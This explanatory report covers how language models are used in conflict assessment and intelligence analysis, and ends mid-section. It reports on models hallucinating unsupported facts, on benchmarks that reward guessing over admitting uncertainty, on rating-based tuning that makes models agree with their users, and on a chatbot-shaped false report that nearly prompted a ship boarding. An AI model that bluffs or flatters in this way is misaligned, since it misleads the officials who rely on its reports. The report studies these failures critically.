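# Large language models in international security analysis: how AI-supported conflict assessments are made, tested and accounted for

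## Conflict assessment and the place of language models in it

A conflict assessment is a judgement, made for a decision-maker, about what is happening in a conflict, why, and what is likely to happen next. It may be a paragraph in a morning briefing or a long study of one country. Analysts now do part of this work with large language models (LLMs), systems trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text.

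Intelligence agencies write many of these assessments. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a study by an American think tank with Australian partners, describes the job as working out what foreign actors intend and do, to warn policymakers of changes that affect national interests. The change may be a single event, such as an election, or a trend, such as rising tension between two states. Defence and foreign ministries, the political departments of the United Nations, and regional bodies such as the African Union also write their own assessments. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) reports that the European Union's diplomatic service and the Commission's research centre identify countries at risk of violent conflict and produce joint analyses meant to prompt early action. University projects supply much of the data.

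The readers of conflict assessments are ministers, ambassadors, military planners and aid officials, who may respond by withdrawing staff, sending a mediator, moving money or doing nothing. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) cites the view of Mark Lowenthal, a former CIA official, that analysis should reduce policymakers' uncertainty and leave the decisions to them. An assessment can therefore fail by being wrong or by sounding more certain than its evidence allows.

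### From a report to a decision

Most assessments follow roughly the same steps. Staff collect reports, and coders record the events in them as rows in a table, each with a date, a place, actors and an event type. A statistical model or a group of experts uses the table to produce a forecast or a set of scenarios. An analyst then drafts a text, colleagues review it, and it reaches the decision-maker through a briefer or a secure website. The decision-maker's questions guide what staff collect next. When time is short, people skip steps, and a duty officer can turn an embassy cable into a finished paragraph in an hour.

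In an invented case, gunmen from a rebel group called the Northern Front fire on a police post outside the town of Belsar at dawn on 3 March and withdraw within the hour. Local radio reports "several" dead. The interior ministry announces the deaths of two officers, while the rebels claim fourteen dead on their Telegram channel. A news agency runs the story and dozens of websites copy it. In another country's foreign ministry, software gathers all this overnight, and an LLM translates it and sorts it by country for the desk officer.

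The attack is then coded as data, and the result depends on who codes it. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) is a research organisation whose staff record political violence and protest worldwide, from sources in more than 75 languages, and publish weekly after internal review. It sorts events into six types: battles, protests, riots, explosions and remote violence, violence against civilians, and non-violent "strategic developments". It records the Belsar attack as a battle because police count as state forces and both sides were armed. It records two deaths because it uses the lowest figure when sources conflict, until a better one is available. Had the radio report been the only source, ACLED would have recorded "several" as 3 or 10, depending on the scale and context of the attack. If the report had mentioned only "casualties", it would have recorded 0. A trader killed in the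 crossfire would raise the battle's death toll, but the event would not appear in a search for attacks that targeted civilians.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University, records only lethal violence. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines an event as an incident in which an organised actor uses armed force against another organised actor or civilians, directly causing at least one death at a specific place and date. UCDP classifies events as state-based conflict, non-state conflict between organised groups, or one-sided violence against civilians. Each event has a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths. For Belsar, the low estimate would be 2, and the rebels' claim of 14 would be the high estimate only if the coder found it reasonable. The coders are full-time employees who often follow the same countries for years. More than fifty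 automatic tests flag inconsistencies, and a person makes every correction.

The two projects' records would differ more if nobody had died at Belsar, because ACLED would still have a row for the event and UCDP would have none. UCDP's yearly dataset also includes only pairs of adversaries whose violence has caused at least 25 deaths in a calendar year, so it may omit a new rebellion. That suits its stated purpose, which is to allow comparison across countries and decades rather than to give the fullest picture of one conflict at one moment. UCDP also releases candidate events monthly, under the same definition of an event, for users who cannot wait a year.

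GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone) works without human coders. Software scans the world's news and assigns each event to one of more than 300 types, which cover far more than violence. The database is updated every 15 minutes, according to the GDELT Project's *Querying, Analyzing and Downloading*. *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database* (2025) compares 1,200 records from 2021 with the original articles. It rates the coding of participants and event types as correct in about 56 per cent of cases from English articles and 53 per cent from others, even with incomplete entries counted as correct. In a separate count of American events, up to a fifth of the data was duplicate. With dozens of websites copying one agency story, GDELT could easily record Belsar as several attacks.

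LLMs have since made it harder to tell hand-coded conflict data from automatically coded data. GDELT Cloud's *Conflict Data* offers events coded by AI in ACLED's categories, independently of ACLED. A desk officer who sees those categories therefore cannot assume that ACLED's researchers coded or reviewed the events.

At the foreign ministry, a forecasting model is updated with the new row. Belsar's district had been quiet for two years, and the estimated chance of at least 25 deaths there in the next three months rises from 4 to 9 per cent. Planners add a scenario on how the Front might respond if the government sent a brigade. The desk officer then asks an LLM to draft half a page from the file. The draft includes the sentence "The attack killed fourteen officers and was the Front's third in the district this year."

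Both halves are wrong. The figure of fourteen comes from the rebels' own channel but is given without attribution, and the "third" has no source. A reviewer who knows the ministry's figure notices the problem with the fourteen but misses the "third", which reads like the text around it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence, may contribute. The next morning a briefer tells the minister that attacks in the district are increasing, and the minister considers withdrawing aid workers.

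### How a language model writes, and why it invents

An LLM works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "The attack on the police post killed", it computes a probability for each token that might follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers first fit the model to a very large amount of text, up to a cutoff date. They then adjust it to follow instructions, typically using people's ratings of its answers. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research*, point out that a model on its own cannot check a statement against reality and produces true and fabricated sentences with equal fluency. The later adjustment also makes the model inclined to agree with its user. An analyst who asks whether the Front is preparing an offensive may get a yes partly for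 that reason.

Hallucination is the usual name for a fluent statement that neither the model's sources nor the facts support. Errors in the training text explain some of it, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that it would arise even from error-free text. They compare writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and false. Any language model can do this sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then show that

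error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to false statements, which is small when one true birthday competes with 364 false ones. The term δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. A model will therefore make up facts when it has no way to tell true statements from false ones. Isolated facts, unlike grammar, have no pattern for a model to learn. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. It should make few errors on national capitals, which appear constantly. Much of what a conflict analyst needs, such as the date of a skirmish or the name of a district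 commander, is more like the birthdays.

The theorem applies to models before their later training. That training reduces the problem, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it persists because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher if it always guesses. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 3 requires more than 75 per cent confidence. A ministry that picks its model from an accuracy ranking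 may therefore favour one that guesses when it is unsure.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no LLM can match the truth on every possible input, and concludes that, if the proof is right, the practical aim is to manage and disclose the problem. Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to incentives rather than to an inherent defect. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a model that may decline to answer can avoid many falsehoods without knowing everything. Current models still have large gaps in their knowledge. The highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, is 68 per cent, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

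No model could have learned about Belsar from training text written before 3 March. A search component therefore finds relevant passages in a store of documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its draft. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It gives the model recent and confidential material, and it gives the analyst passages to check the draft against. According to *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), RAG lowers the rate of invented content but does not eliminate it, and nothing in the writing marks an unsupported date or figure.

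*SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, cites tests of legal research tools in which hallucination rates reached 33 per cent despite retrieval. It gives three causes: the retrieved passages may be on the right topic but lack the needed fact, the documents may contradict one another, or the model may fail to use material in the middle of a long input. Conflict reporting is prone to all three, especially contradiction. The "third attack" at Belsar could have come from a retrieved report about the neighbouring district. The survey adds that when a system works in several rounds, using its own intermediate text in the next search, a false claim can spread to later rounds and become entrenched.

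### Counting the errors

To measure how often its system makes errors, an agency needs a set of reports that people have already labelled. In a hypothetical example, an agency has 1,000 such reports, 100 of which describe attacks on civilians, and asks a model to find those 100.

| | Attack on civilians | No attack on civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the report | 80 | 40 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 860 |

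Precision is the share of flagged reports that were flagged correctly, here 80 out of 120, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of real attacks that the model found, here 80 out of 100, or 80 per cent. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.73, and it is low if either one is low. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 reports sorted correctly. It is 94 per cent here but nearly useless, because a model that flagged nothing would score 90 per cent.

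F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but users seldom do. An early-warning desk, which flags a rising risk of violence in time to act, may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one massacre, while an analyst counting attacks for a published table may not accept as many. The figure of about 55 per cent for GDELT resembles precision because the researchers started from records that GDELT already held. Their sample could not include attacks that GDELT had missed, so the figure does not measure recall.

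### Testing a system and answering for it

Such measurements are part of validation, which means showing by test that a system is accurate enough for a stated use. Accountability means that a named person or body must explain a result, can be examined on it, and bears consequences for it. Either can exist without the other. Suppose the ministry had tested its forecasting model on ten years of data and found it accurate enough. A contractor built the model, a data team runs it, and the desk officer copied the 9 per cent into the draft. If aid workers die in a town that the model rated calm, the minister may find nobody whose job it was to defend the number. The half-page on Belsar has the opposite problem. It carries the desk officer's name, but that name is no evidence that the "third attack" happened, and nobody has measured how often the drafting tool's text contains invented details.

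McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, argues that the human analyst must remain responsible for the assessment and answer for it to decision-makers. McMahon wants the American analytic standards, the professional rules on sourcing, uncertainty and argument, amended to make that explicit. McMahon also argues that the tools must cite the original documents, so that an analyst can open them, check them against the text and reproduce the finding. At Belsar, that check would have taken a few minutes and shown whether there were dated, sourced reports of two earlier attacks in the district.

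## What governments and international organisations use the models for

Governments seldom publish how they write their conflict assessments. When officials do speak about AI, they may mean software that finds ships in satellite images, a program that transcribes phone calls, or a chatbot that drafts a paragraph. Only the chatbot is sure to be a language model. Almost two years before ChatGPT came out, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, announced that it had fully embraced AI (Reuters, *Britain's GCHQ cyber spies embrace the AI revolution*, 2021). It was describing machine learning that finds patterns in vast amounts of data, for use against disinformation and child abusers.

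The older systems and the newer ones make different kinds of mistakes. An image detector may mistake a fuel truck for a missile launcher, and its owner can count such mistakes by testing it on labelled images. A drafting model can also hallucinate, as in the Belsar example, and counting the hallucinations requires checking every sentence.

### The CIA

The fullest official account of LLMs in intelligence analysis comes from remarks by Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, at a Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) event on 9 April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Politico's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026) describes the 300 as projects the agency tested and gives translation and the processing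 of large datasets as examples, so the figure is not a count of language models or of tools in daily use.

Ellis disclosed little about the report beyond its existence. Neither article gives the report's subject, the model that produced it, the material the model worked from, or any checks made before it went out, and neither mentions whether a policymaker read it. Its exact date is also unclear, but it falls between the start of 2025 and the speech.

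Later coverage in Politico and Semafor made stronger claims about the report than anything either outlet quoted from Ellis. Politico called it "autonomous", which is the reporter's word and not a quotation. Eight days after the speech, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said in its opening line that no human had been involved, and further down that this "may be" the first such report. An agency could truthfully say that AI "generated" a report if a system had chosen the topic, searched the files and released the text unaided, or if an analyst had asked a chatbot for a draft and then corrected it extensively.

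It is also unclear whether the document was an assessment. Legal Tech Monitor's *The silent revolution scaling the CIA's AI frontier* (2026) calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the branch that recruits and runs foreign sources. That branch reports what its sources say, and analysts elsewhere in the agency judge what it means. Only this outlet links the document to the directorate, but if it is right, the machine may have put an officer's notes into a standard format, which is a much smaller step than forecasting a war.

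American intelligence agencies already wanted machine-written analysis in about 2018, when the Director of National Intelligence sponsored a public contest to see how well an algorithm could imitate an analyst's report. Breaking Defense reported that the best entry, by a French programmer, looked good but did not make much sense, though the director's office called the results "highly encouraging".

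Ellis said the agency plans to put AI "co-workers", a kind of classified generative AI, into all its analytic platforms within a couple of years. They would draft key judgements, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, and flag trends for analysts to examine. Within a decade, officers would manage teams of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Government Executive's fuller version of the Defense One article adds that people would stay in the process, and Politico quotes Ellis as promising that "human beings are the ones making key decisions".

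Ellis also said of the co-workers, "It won't do the thinking for our analysts." That is hard to reconcile with the first task on the list, drafting key judgements, which are the conclusions at the head of an assessment and often the only part a minister reads. An analyst who starts from a model's draft is checking a conclusion rather than reaching one, and this is the situation in which automation bias arises. The risk will depend largely on whether analysts write down their own view before they see the draft, which Ellis did not address in the speech.

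The CIA's established uses come earlier in the process. Ewbank (2024), a former CIA deputy director for digital innovation, lists content triage, translation and transcription, and names a platform called OSIRIS as the most vivid example. Automating these tasks lets analysts get through more material, and the analysts still write the judgements. It can still distort those judgements, for example when triage software ranks a relevant report so low that no analyst reads it.

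The CIA's leadership wants to adopt AI quickly. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes the director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. He plans to correct course along the way. That works when errors are found soon, as when a linguist reads a bad translation the same day, but a wrong judgement about a rebel group's intentions may take a year to discover, if it is found at all.

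### Machine-made products at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces American intelligence from imagery and maps, already circulates products that no person has worked on. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, disclosed this in June 2025. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the agency puts a template around each of these products with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). A matrix in the template shows which steps a machine performed, whether exploitation (establishing what the image shows) or dissemination of the result. Software fills in the matrix from information in the product.

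Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know what they were looking at, so that they could weigh the risk and ask questions. The agency would not release a picture of the template or its full wording. As Whitworth described it, the template shows how a product was made but not how often products of that kind are wrong. Whitworth also said that a person may need to double-check a model's output in targeting, navigation safety and warning. Warning is the part of the agency's work closest to conflict assessment.

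Most of this work does not use language models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, the record of a public conversation, Whitworth contrasted ChatGPT and other text models with computer vision, the agency's speciality. Analysts, some with thirty or forty years of experience, label objects in images, and a model learns from the labels to find similar objects in new images. The objects may fill 0.00002 per cent of the image, a figure that Whitworth deliberately made imprecise. Maven, the central programme in this work, grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project.

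The Maven system is past the trial stage. Markham (2026), the agency's deputy director, told a House subcommittee in *National Security Space Programs* that Maven has over 30,000 active users. Markham also said that automated tools for detecting changes, extracting features and recognising patterns now do about 30 per cent of "basic analytic work", but did not define that term. Military commands told the agency that Maven had cut the time to detect an object by up to 80 per cent in some cases. These performance figures all measure volume or speed and do not include error rates. The pressure to automate will grow in any case, since Bredenkamp, in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, expects the agency's incoming data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

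The agency turned later to generative AI, which includes LLMs. In May 2025 it was preparing to roll out the technology, according to *NGA to Roll Out Generative AI for Geospatial Data Analysis* (Smith, 2025). In February 2026 its analysts at US Indo-Pacific Command tested AI tools in simulated crises during an exercise with Japan and Australia, though Markham's testimony does not identify the tools as language models.

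In June 2026 Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the associate operations director, described using an AI agent at work to think through problems. Defense One's *Want to join NGA?* (2026) quotes Baker as having moved from using it to understand history towards using it to "try to predict and understand the future". Senior intelligence officials rarely describe their own use of such a tool for something close to forecasting. However, this is one person's habit and is not tied to any product, and there is no record of how the predictions turned out.

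Baker added that every recruit must show some ability with AI and that all existing staff receive training. Another NGA official, a deputy director responsible for staff development, had recently said they feared employees would come to depend on AI and lose their skills. Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, who now leads the agency, does not intend to replace human analysts with machines. It also describes a planned framework that would extend AI across the whole intelligence cycle.

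### Pentagon chatbots and the Chinese ship

The Pentagon gave its personnel a secure chatbot platform in December 2025. *Military expert gives insight on Department of War's new AI tool* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a way for staff to gain experience with the technology in a protected setting. General-purpose tools are hard to place in an inventory of uses because staff can use the same chatbot for a travel memo or a threat assessment, and a count of users would not distinguish between the two.

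During the 2026 war with Iran, commanders nearly acted on an assessment that a chatbot had shaped. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the American military that spring. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

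Two sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. According to CNN, officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation. They found that an analyst at a special operations command had used AI to help compile it, and that a chatbot had misidentified the material on board. They then called off the operation. One source described the report as "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

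The story relies on four anonymous sources, and its most alarming phrase is the opinion of one of them. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying. The published details do not identify the chatbot, so the case is not evidence against the Pentagon's own platform. The type of error is also unclear. The model may have misread a cargo document, misclassified an industrial part that has both civilian and nuclear uses, or invented the cargo. Better retrieval might prevent the first mistake but not the second.

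If the account is accurate, a person prepared the report, and people read it, passed it on and planned an operation around it. This formally resembles the arrangement Ellis promised at the CIA, with people making the key decisions, but apparently nobody traced the central claim to its source until a boarding party was getting ready.

CNN presents the incident in the context of a drive to use AI in nearly every part of military and intelligence work. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, published a strategy for speeding up military AI and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Those barriers may include reviews like the one that stopped the boarding, although CNN does not make this connection.

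### Britain

The public record for Britain is much thinner. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the London campaign group Privacy International on 3 November 2026, examines how the intelligence agencies use AI and how the law regulates that use. It finds that the agencies are "likely" using AI to summarise, translate, pick out key information in a "sea of data", analyse sentiment and profile people.

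Privacy International calls the uses on its list "likely" because, it says, it had limited public information and relied on assumptions based on what other countries do and what the tools can do. The inference is reasonable, since British agencies work closely with American ones, have similarly large amounts of material to process and can buy similar software. But it cannot show which agency uses which model, whether a tool is on trial or in regular service, or who checks the output. Some of the listed uses, such as sentiment analysis and profiling, do not need an LLM. The group's legal findings, on exemptions and gaps in the rules, are firmer because they rest on published statutes.

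Semafor also reports that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was already using AI in 2024, but does not describe the task. This report and GCHQ's 2021 statement support the view that British agencies use some kind of AI, but neither gives any detail about language models in their assessments.

### The United Nations

The UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA), which follows conflicts, supports mediators and advises the Secretary-General, is more open about its use of LLMs than any intelligence service. It set up an Innovation Cell in January 2020 to try out new technologies. DPPA states on its public page that the Cell trains political affairs officers to use generative AI to analyse conflicts, prepare briefings and bring information together, in line with UN guidance on ethics. An annual course for peace and security staff, run with partners such as the Qatar Computing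 Research Institute, now covers LLMs and AI agents.

The department has approved LLMs for the core of assessment work, and its officers, not a central system, operate them. Training does not show how many officers went on to use the tools, or how many briefings now contain text written by a model.

The Cell's other projects include Digital Dialogues and Diplomatic Pulse. Digital Dialogues lets senior officials consult up to 1,000 people at once, in their own languages and dialects, and identifies points of agreement on matters such as a ceasefire. UN political missions around the world have used it, so it has passed the pilot stage. Participants can stay anonymous, which the department considers especially helpful to women in conflict areas. Analysts use the results in assessments as evidence of what people think, and have to consider who was able to join. Diplomatic Pulse, which anyone may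 use, searches the official press releases of all member states and produces summary reports.

DPPA calls Digital Dialogues "AI-powered" but does not name the type of model. Some of DPPA's language work predates the current systems, including the collections of Iraqi, Yemeni, Sudanese and Libyan Arabic that it built with two universities so that computers could handle the dialects. Geoguard, which turns satellite data on rainfall, temperature and soil moisture into climate analysis, is not a language model.

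The UN Operations and Crisis Centre (UNOCC), DPPA's information managers and the UN Development Programme took part in a 2026 panel on AI in conflict prevention. The account by UNSSC, the UN's staff college, names no LLM system at any of the three, so it is better evidence of practitioners' concerns than of LLM use. The practitioners warned that AI cannot make up for poor data and may amplify its faults. They added that a local analyst may sense tension before it appears in any dataset. They also considered false information useful, because a manipulated report can reveal what an actor wants others to believe. The rebels' claim of fourteen dead at Belsar is worth keeping for that reason, provided that the draft attributes it to them.

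In a separate series of webinars, UN speakers said that the organisation was already using AI across its peace and security work. According to UNSSC, one of them, Avishan Bodjnoud, believes the UN should introduce AI only where it measurably improves effectiveness by taking over repetitive, low-value tasks. DPPA trains its officers to use generative AI for conflict analysis, which is hardly a task of that kind. The clearest field example in the series is a WhatsApp chatbot in Yemen that brought more women and young people into consultations for a mediation process but did not assess the conflict.

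### The European Union, NATO and regional bodies

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the EU's diplomatic service brought researchers and officials together in Brussels on 19 March 2025 to discuss AI in early warning. Schvitz and colleagues report a survey of the policymakers who took part. Most used quantitative data regularly, but few had adopted AI tools. The policymakers lacked time, training, and access to suitable data and software, and they doubted the quality of the data. Many wanted automation that would fit into the reports and briefings they already write.

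Researchers at the workshop presented LLMs as a promising method, including work that combined them with network analysis to study relations between states. The conclusions recommend LLM-based chatbots as a simple way for policymakers to query forecasts, alongside interactive dashboards. Neither use of LLMs was routine EU practice at that point. The survey is now more than twenty months old, and use has probably risen since. But officials who attend a workshop on AI are presumably keener on it than their colleagues, so adoption across the institutions in early 2025 may have been even lower than the survey found.

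In 2025, NATO bought a version of the Maven software from the American company Palantir for its operational command. The package includes language models and older machine learning, but it is used for planning and targeting as well as intelligence, and the purchase alone does not show that anyone drafts conflict assessments with it. In Africa, the regional blocs ECOWAS and IGAD built their early-warning networks around field monitors who file incident reports, long before LLMs existed. These reports are short and written in several languages, so they are well suited to automatic translation and summary. As with Britain, this makes the use of LLMs plausible but does not show that it happens.

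### China

The available evidence on Chinese use comes from companies rather than the state. MizarVision, a private firm, advertises that it located American weapons in the Middle East before the 2026 escalation with Iran and worked out how US carrier groups refuel. It also claims to have followed the American build-up before the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, "months in advance". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the firm publishes no client list, does not disclose the sources of its satellite, flight and shipping data, and did not answer requests for comment. Outsiders could in principle test this kind of warning intelligence against dated predictions, but the firm's account of its own successes is weak evidence. The advertised results also concern finding and tracking equipment, which suggests image analysis more than language models.

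Lyngaas, in *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, reports that OpenAI found a Chinese law enforcement official had used ChatGPT like a diary to record an alleged covert campaign to intimidate dissidents abroad. The campaign was an influence operation and did not involve assessing conflicts, but the case shows that a supplier can see uses that a government would not announce. It also suggests that officials use commercial chatbots for sensitive work, whether or not their institutions have approved it.

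### Who supplied the information

| Institution and task | Human role | Stage | Origin of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA: triage, translation, transcription | Analysts work from the output | In use by 2024 | Former official (Ewbank) |
| CIA: generating an intelligence report | Not disclosed | First report announced in April 2026 | Deputy director's speech |
| CIA: drafting key judgements, checking drafts | Analysts are to decide | Planned | Deputy director's speech |
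| NGA: reading and distributing imagery, mainly by computer vision | None in some products | Routine | Directors' statements, testimony to Congress |
| US special operations command: identifying a ship's cargo | Analyst prepared the report; officials checked it late | One known case | Four anonymous sources |
| British agencies: summary, translation, search | Unknown | Unknown | Inference by Privacy International |
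| DPPA: conflict analysis, briefings | Political affairs officers use the tools | Training and pilots | The department's own page |
| EU: LLM analysis and chatbots for early warning | Policymakers would query them | Proposed in 2025 | Workshop report and survey |

Most of these entries come from institutions describing themselves. Their officials are well placed to know how AI is used, but they may also have their own reasons for discussing it publicly. Ellis was speaking to a technology and security audience and presented AI as a way to keep ahead of China. Bredenkamp's figure on the growth of data appears in a budget request. Because of secrecy, outsiders cannot check most of what officials say, and they cannot tell from a speech whether AI wrote a classified report well or badly.

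Evidence from outside official announcements is less positive. The EU survey found low adoption while officials elsewhere were announcing progress. The CNN story describes the only documented failure of a chatbot in wartime assessment, and the story came from unnamed sources months after the event. A record that relies heavily on official announcements will contain more successes than failures, whatever the true ratio. It is fairly good evidence that an institution has bought, approved or planned a tool, but it contains little about accuracy. None of the officials quoted here gave an error rate for text that a language model wrote.

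## Turning reports of violence into event data

Academic researchers have measured in some detail how well language models turn reports of violence into coded events, an early step in an assessment.

A coder who opens the agency story about Belsar first decides whether it describes an event the dataset covers. The coder then checks whether the attack is already in the table and whether the story mentions another incident that needs its own row. After these checks, the coder fills in the row. ACLED's coders also add a short prose note describing what happened.

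Researchers can use an LLM for several of these steps. For *CEHA* (2024), a dataset of conflict events in the Horn of Africa, they put the experts' coding instructions into the prompt and asked first whether a document was relevant, then about particular event types. The model had to answer yes or no and give a reason. One version of the prompt also included six solved examples.

Choosing the event type takes more than recognising violent words. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Algerian activist's hunger strike against abuses by the security forces. Under the coding scheme it uses, announcing the strike is a threat, carrying it out is a protest, and ending it after negotiations is yielding, a form of cooperation. The rules also differ between projects. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) points out that BFRS, a dataset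 on political violence in Pakistan, leaves out peaceful protests and separates riots from violent political demonstrations. CAMEO, a scheme common in automated coding, merges those two and includes peaceful protests, so a model that relies on the everyday meaning of "protest" cannot match both sets of rules.

### From word lists to language models

Political scientists began automating this work decades before ChatGPT. The Kansas Event Data System (KEDS), which Philip Schrodt and Deborah Gerner checked against human coders in 1994, picked out the actor, the action and the target in a news sentence. TABARI and PETRARCH followed, using CAMEO's categories. These programs relied on word lists. If the list contained "fire on", the software would code Belsar as an armed attack by the Northern Front on the police, and a researcher could trace that coding back to the entry. If the story read "gunmen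 paid the police post a visit at dawn", the software would probably record nothing. People had to maintain the lists by hand. The programs also often had trouble with the sentence structures of non-Western news reports, as Muki and Owolabi recount in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026).

Trained classifiers learn from examples instead. People label a set of reports, and training adjusts the model until it reproduces their labels. ConfliBERT, released in 2022, is one such model for texts about political conflict. In *ConfliBERT*, Brandt, Alsarra and colleagues (2024) report that the model beat the general-purpose models Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on accuracy, precision and recall within its field, and ran hundreds of times faster. A successor, ConfLlama, applies the approach to Meta's Llama. But people may have to relabel reports whenever a project changes its categories.

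An LLM needs no labelled reports, because the user can paste the codebook into the prompt. A study by He and colleagues tested how much the codebook helps, using four small open models and 1,033 examples in 15 categories. Given only the category names, the models reached an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for all categories) of 0.46. A full codebook with examples and rules for hard cases raised this to 0.63, far above Universal PETRARCH, a dictionary-based coder. However, an older system that combined a smaller language model with hand-written rules scored 0.82. The LLMs were also unstable. Reversing the order of the codebook entries changed 21 per cent of their answers on a subset of 312 examples.

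### Battles and attacks on civilians in West Africa

An overall score does not show whether a model's errors favour one side in a conflict. Muki and Owolabi tested for this with 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, all from ACLED's records for 2020 to 2024. Each sample had equal shares of events with state and non-state actors. Six models sorted the events into ACLED's six types, and ACLED's label counted as the right answer. Four were small general-purpose models that anyone can download: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The researchers made the other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, by training ConfliBERT and Llama on 81,104 ACLED events from Africa.

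The study measures how often a model codes battles as attacks on civilians, which it calls false illegitimation, and how often it codes attacks on civilians as battles, which it calls false legitimation. In the Cameroon sample, Gemma coded 62 of 339 battles as attacks on civilians, a false illegitimation rate of 18.3 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 14.6 to 22.7 per cent). It coded none of the 362 attacks on civilians as battles (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 1.0 per cent). The difference of 18.3 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance.

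| Model (Cameroon) | Accuracy on all six types | Battles coded as attacks on civilians, of 339 | Attacks on civilians coded as battles, of 362 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 62 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69% | 35 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 16 | 6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66% | 14 | 6 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 94% | 2 | 1 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 96% | 1 | 3 |

In Nigeria, Gemma made the same error with 46 of 409 battles and Llama with 25, and again neither coded an attack on civilians as a battle. Mistral and OLMo made few errors of either kind there.

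Gemma's result probably reflects overuse of one label more than bias against any fighter. The paper lists twenty Nigerian events on which the models disagreed, though these are not a random sample. Gemma coded nineteen of them as attacks on civilians, while ACLED coded only four that way. Gemma's nineteen included the arrest of a militia leader and a 24-hour curfew. A curfew involves no battle, so bias against a fighter would not explain that label.

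The word "legitimation" is also too strong. ACLED's label depends on who fought whom, so the attack on the Belsar police post would remain a battle even if the rebels had shot a policeman who had surrendered. This conflicts with Muki and Owolabi's argument that ACLED's two categories map directly onto the line in international humanitarian law between lawful and unlawful force.

The two adapted models, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, would almost certainly do worse on raw news stories than their high scores on this test suggest. The test used ACLED's notes for all six models, and the people who wrote those notes worked for the project that assigned the labels. The two adapted models had also been trained on tens of thousands of notes in the same style. The paper describes no step that kept the test events out of the training set, so data leakage, in which the training data includes the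 test answers, may have raised their scores.

Adding solved examples to the prompt did not reliably help the general models. In Cameroon, three examples per category cut Gemma's gap between the two error rates from 18.3 points to 4.0, but five brought it back up to 8.1. OLMo's gap went from 2.5 points without examples to 1.6 with three and 10.4 with five. Sending doubtful cases to people worked better. Mistral's accuracy in Cameroon rose from about 70 to 81 per cent when it coded only the events on which its adjusted confidence was high, but this left 47 per cent of all events for a human coder.

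### Do the models go easy on soldiers?

Muki and Owolabi also conclude that all six models favour the state. Their main evidence is the statistical parity difference (SPD), which compares how often a model gives a label to each of two groups:

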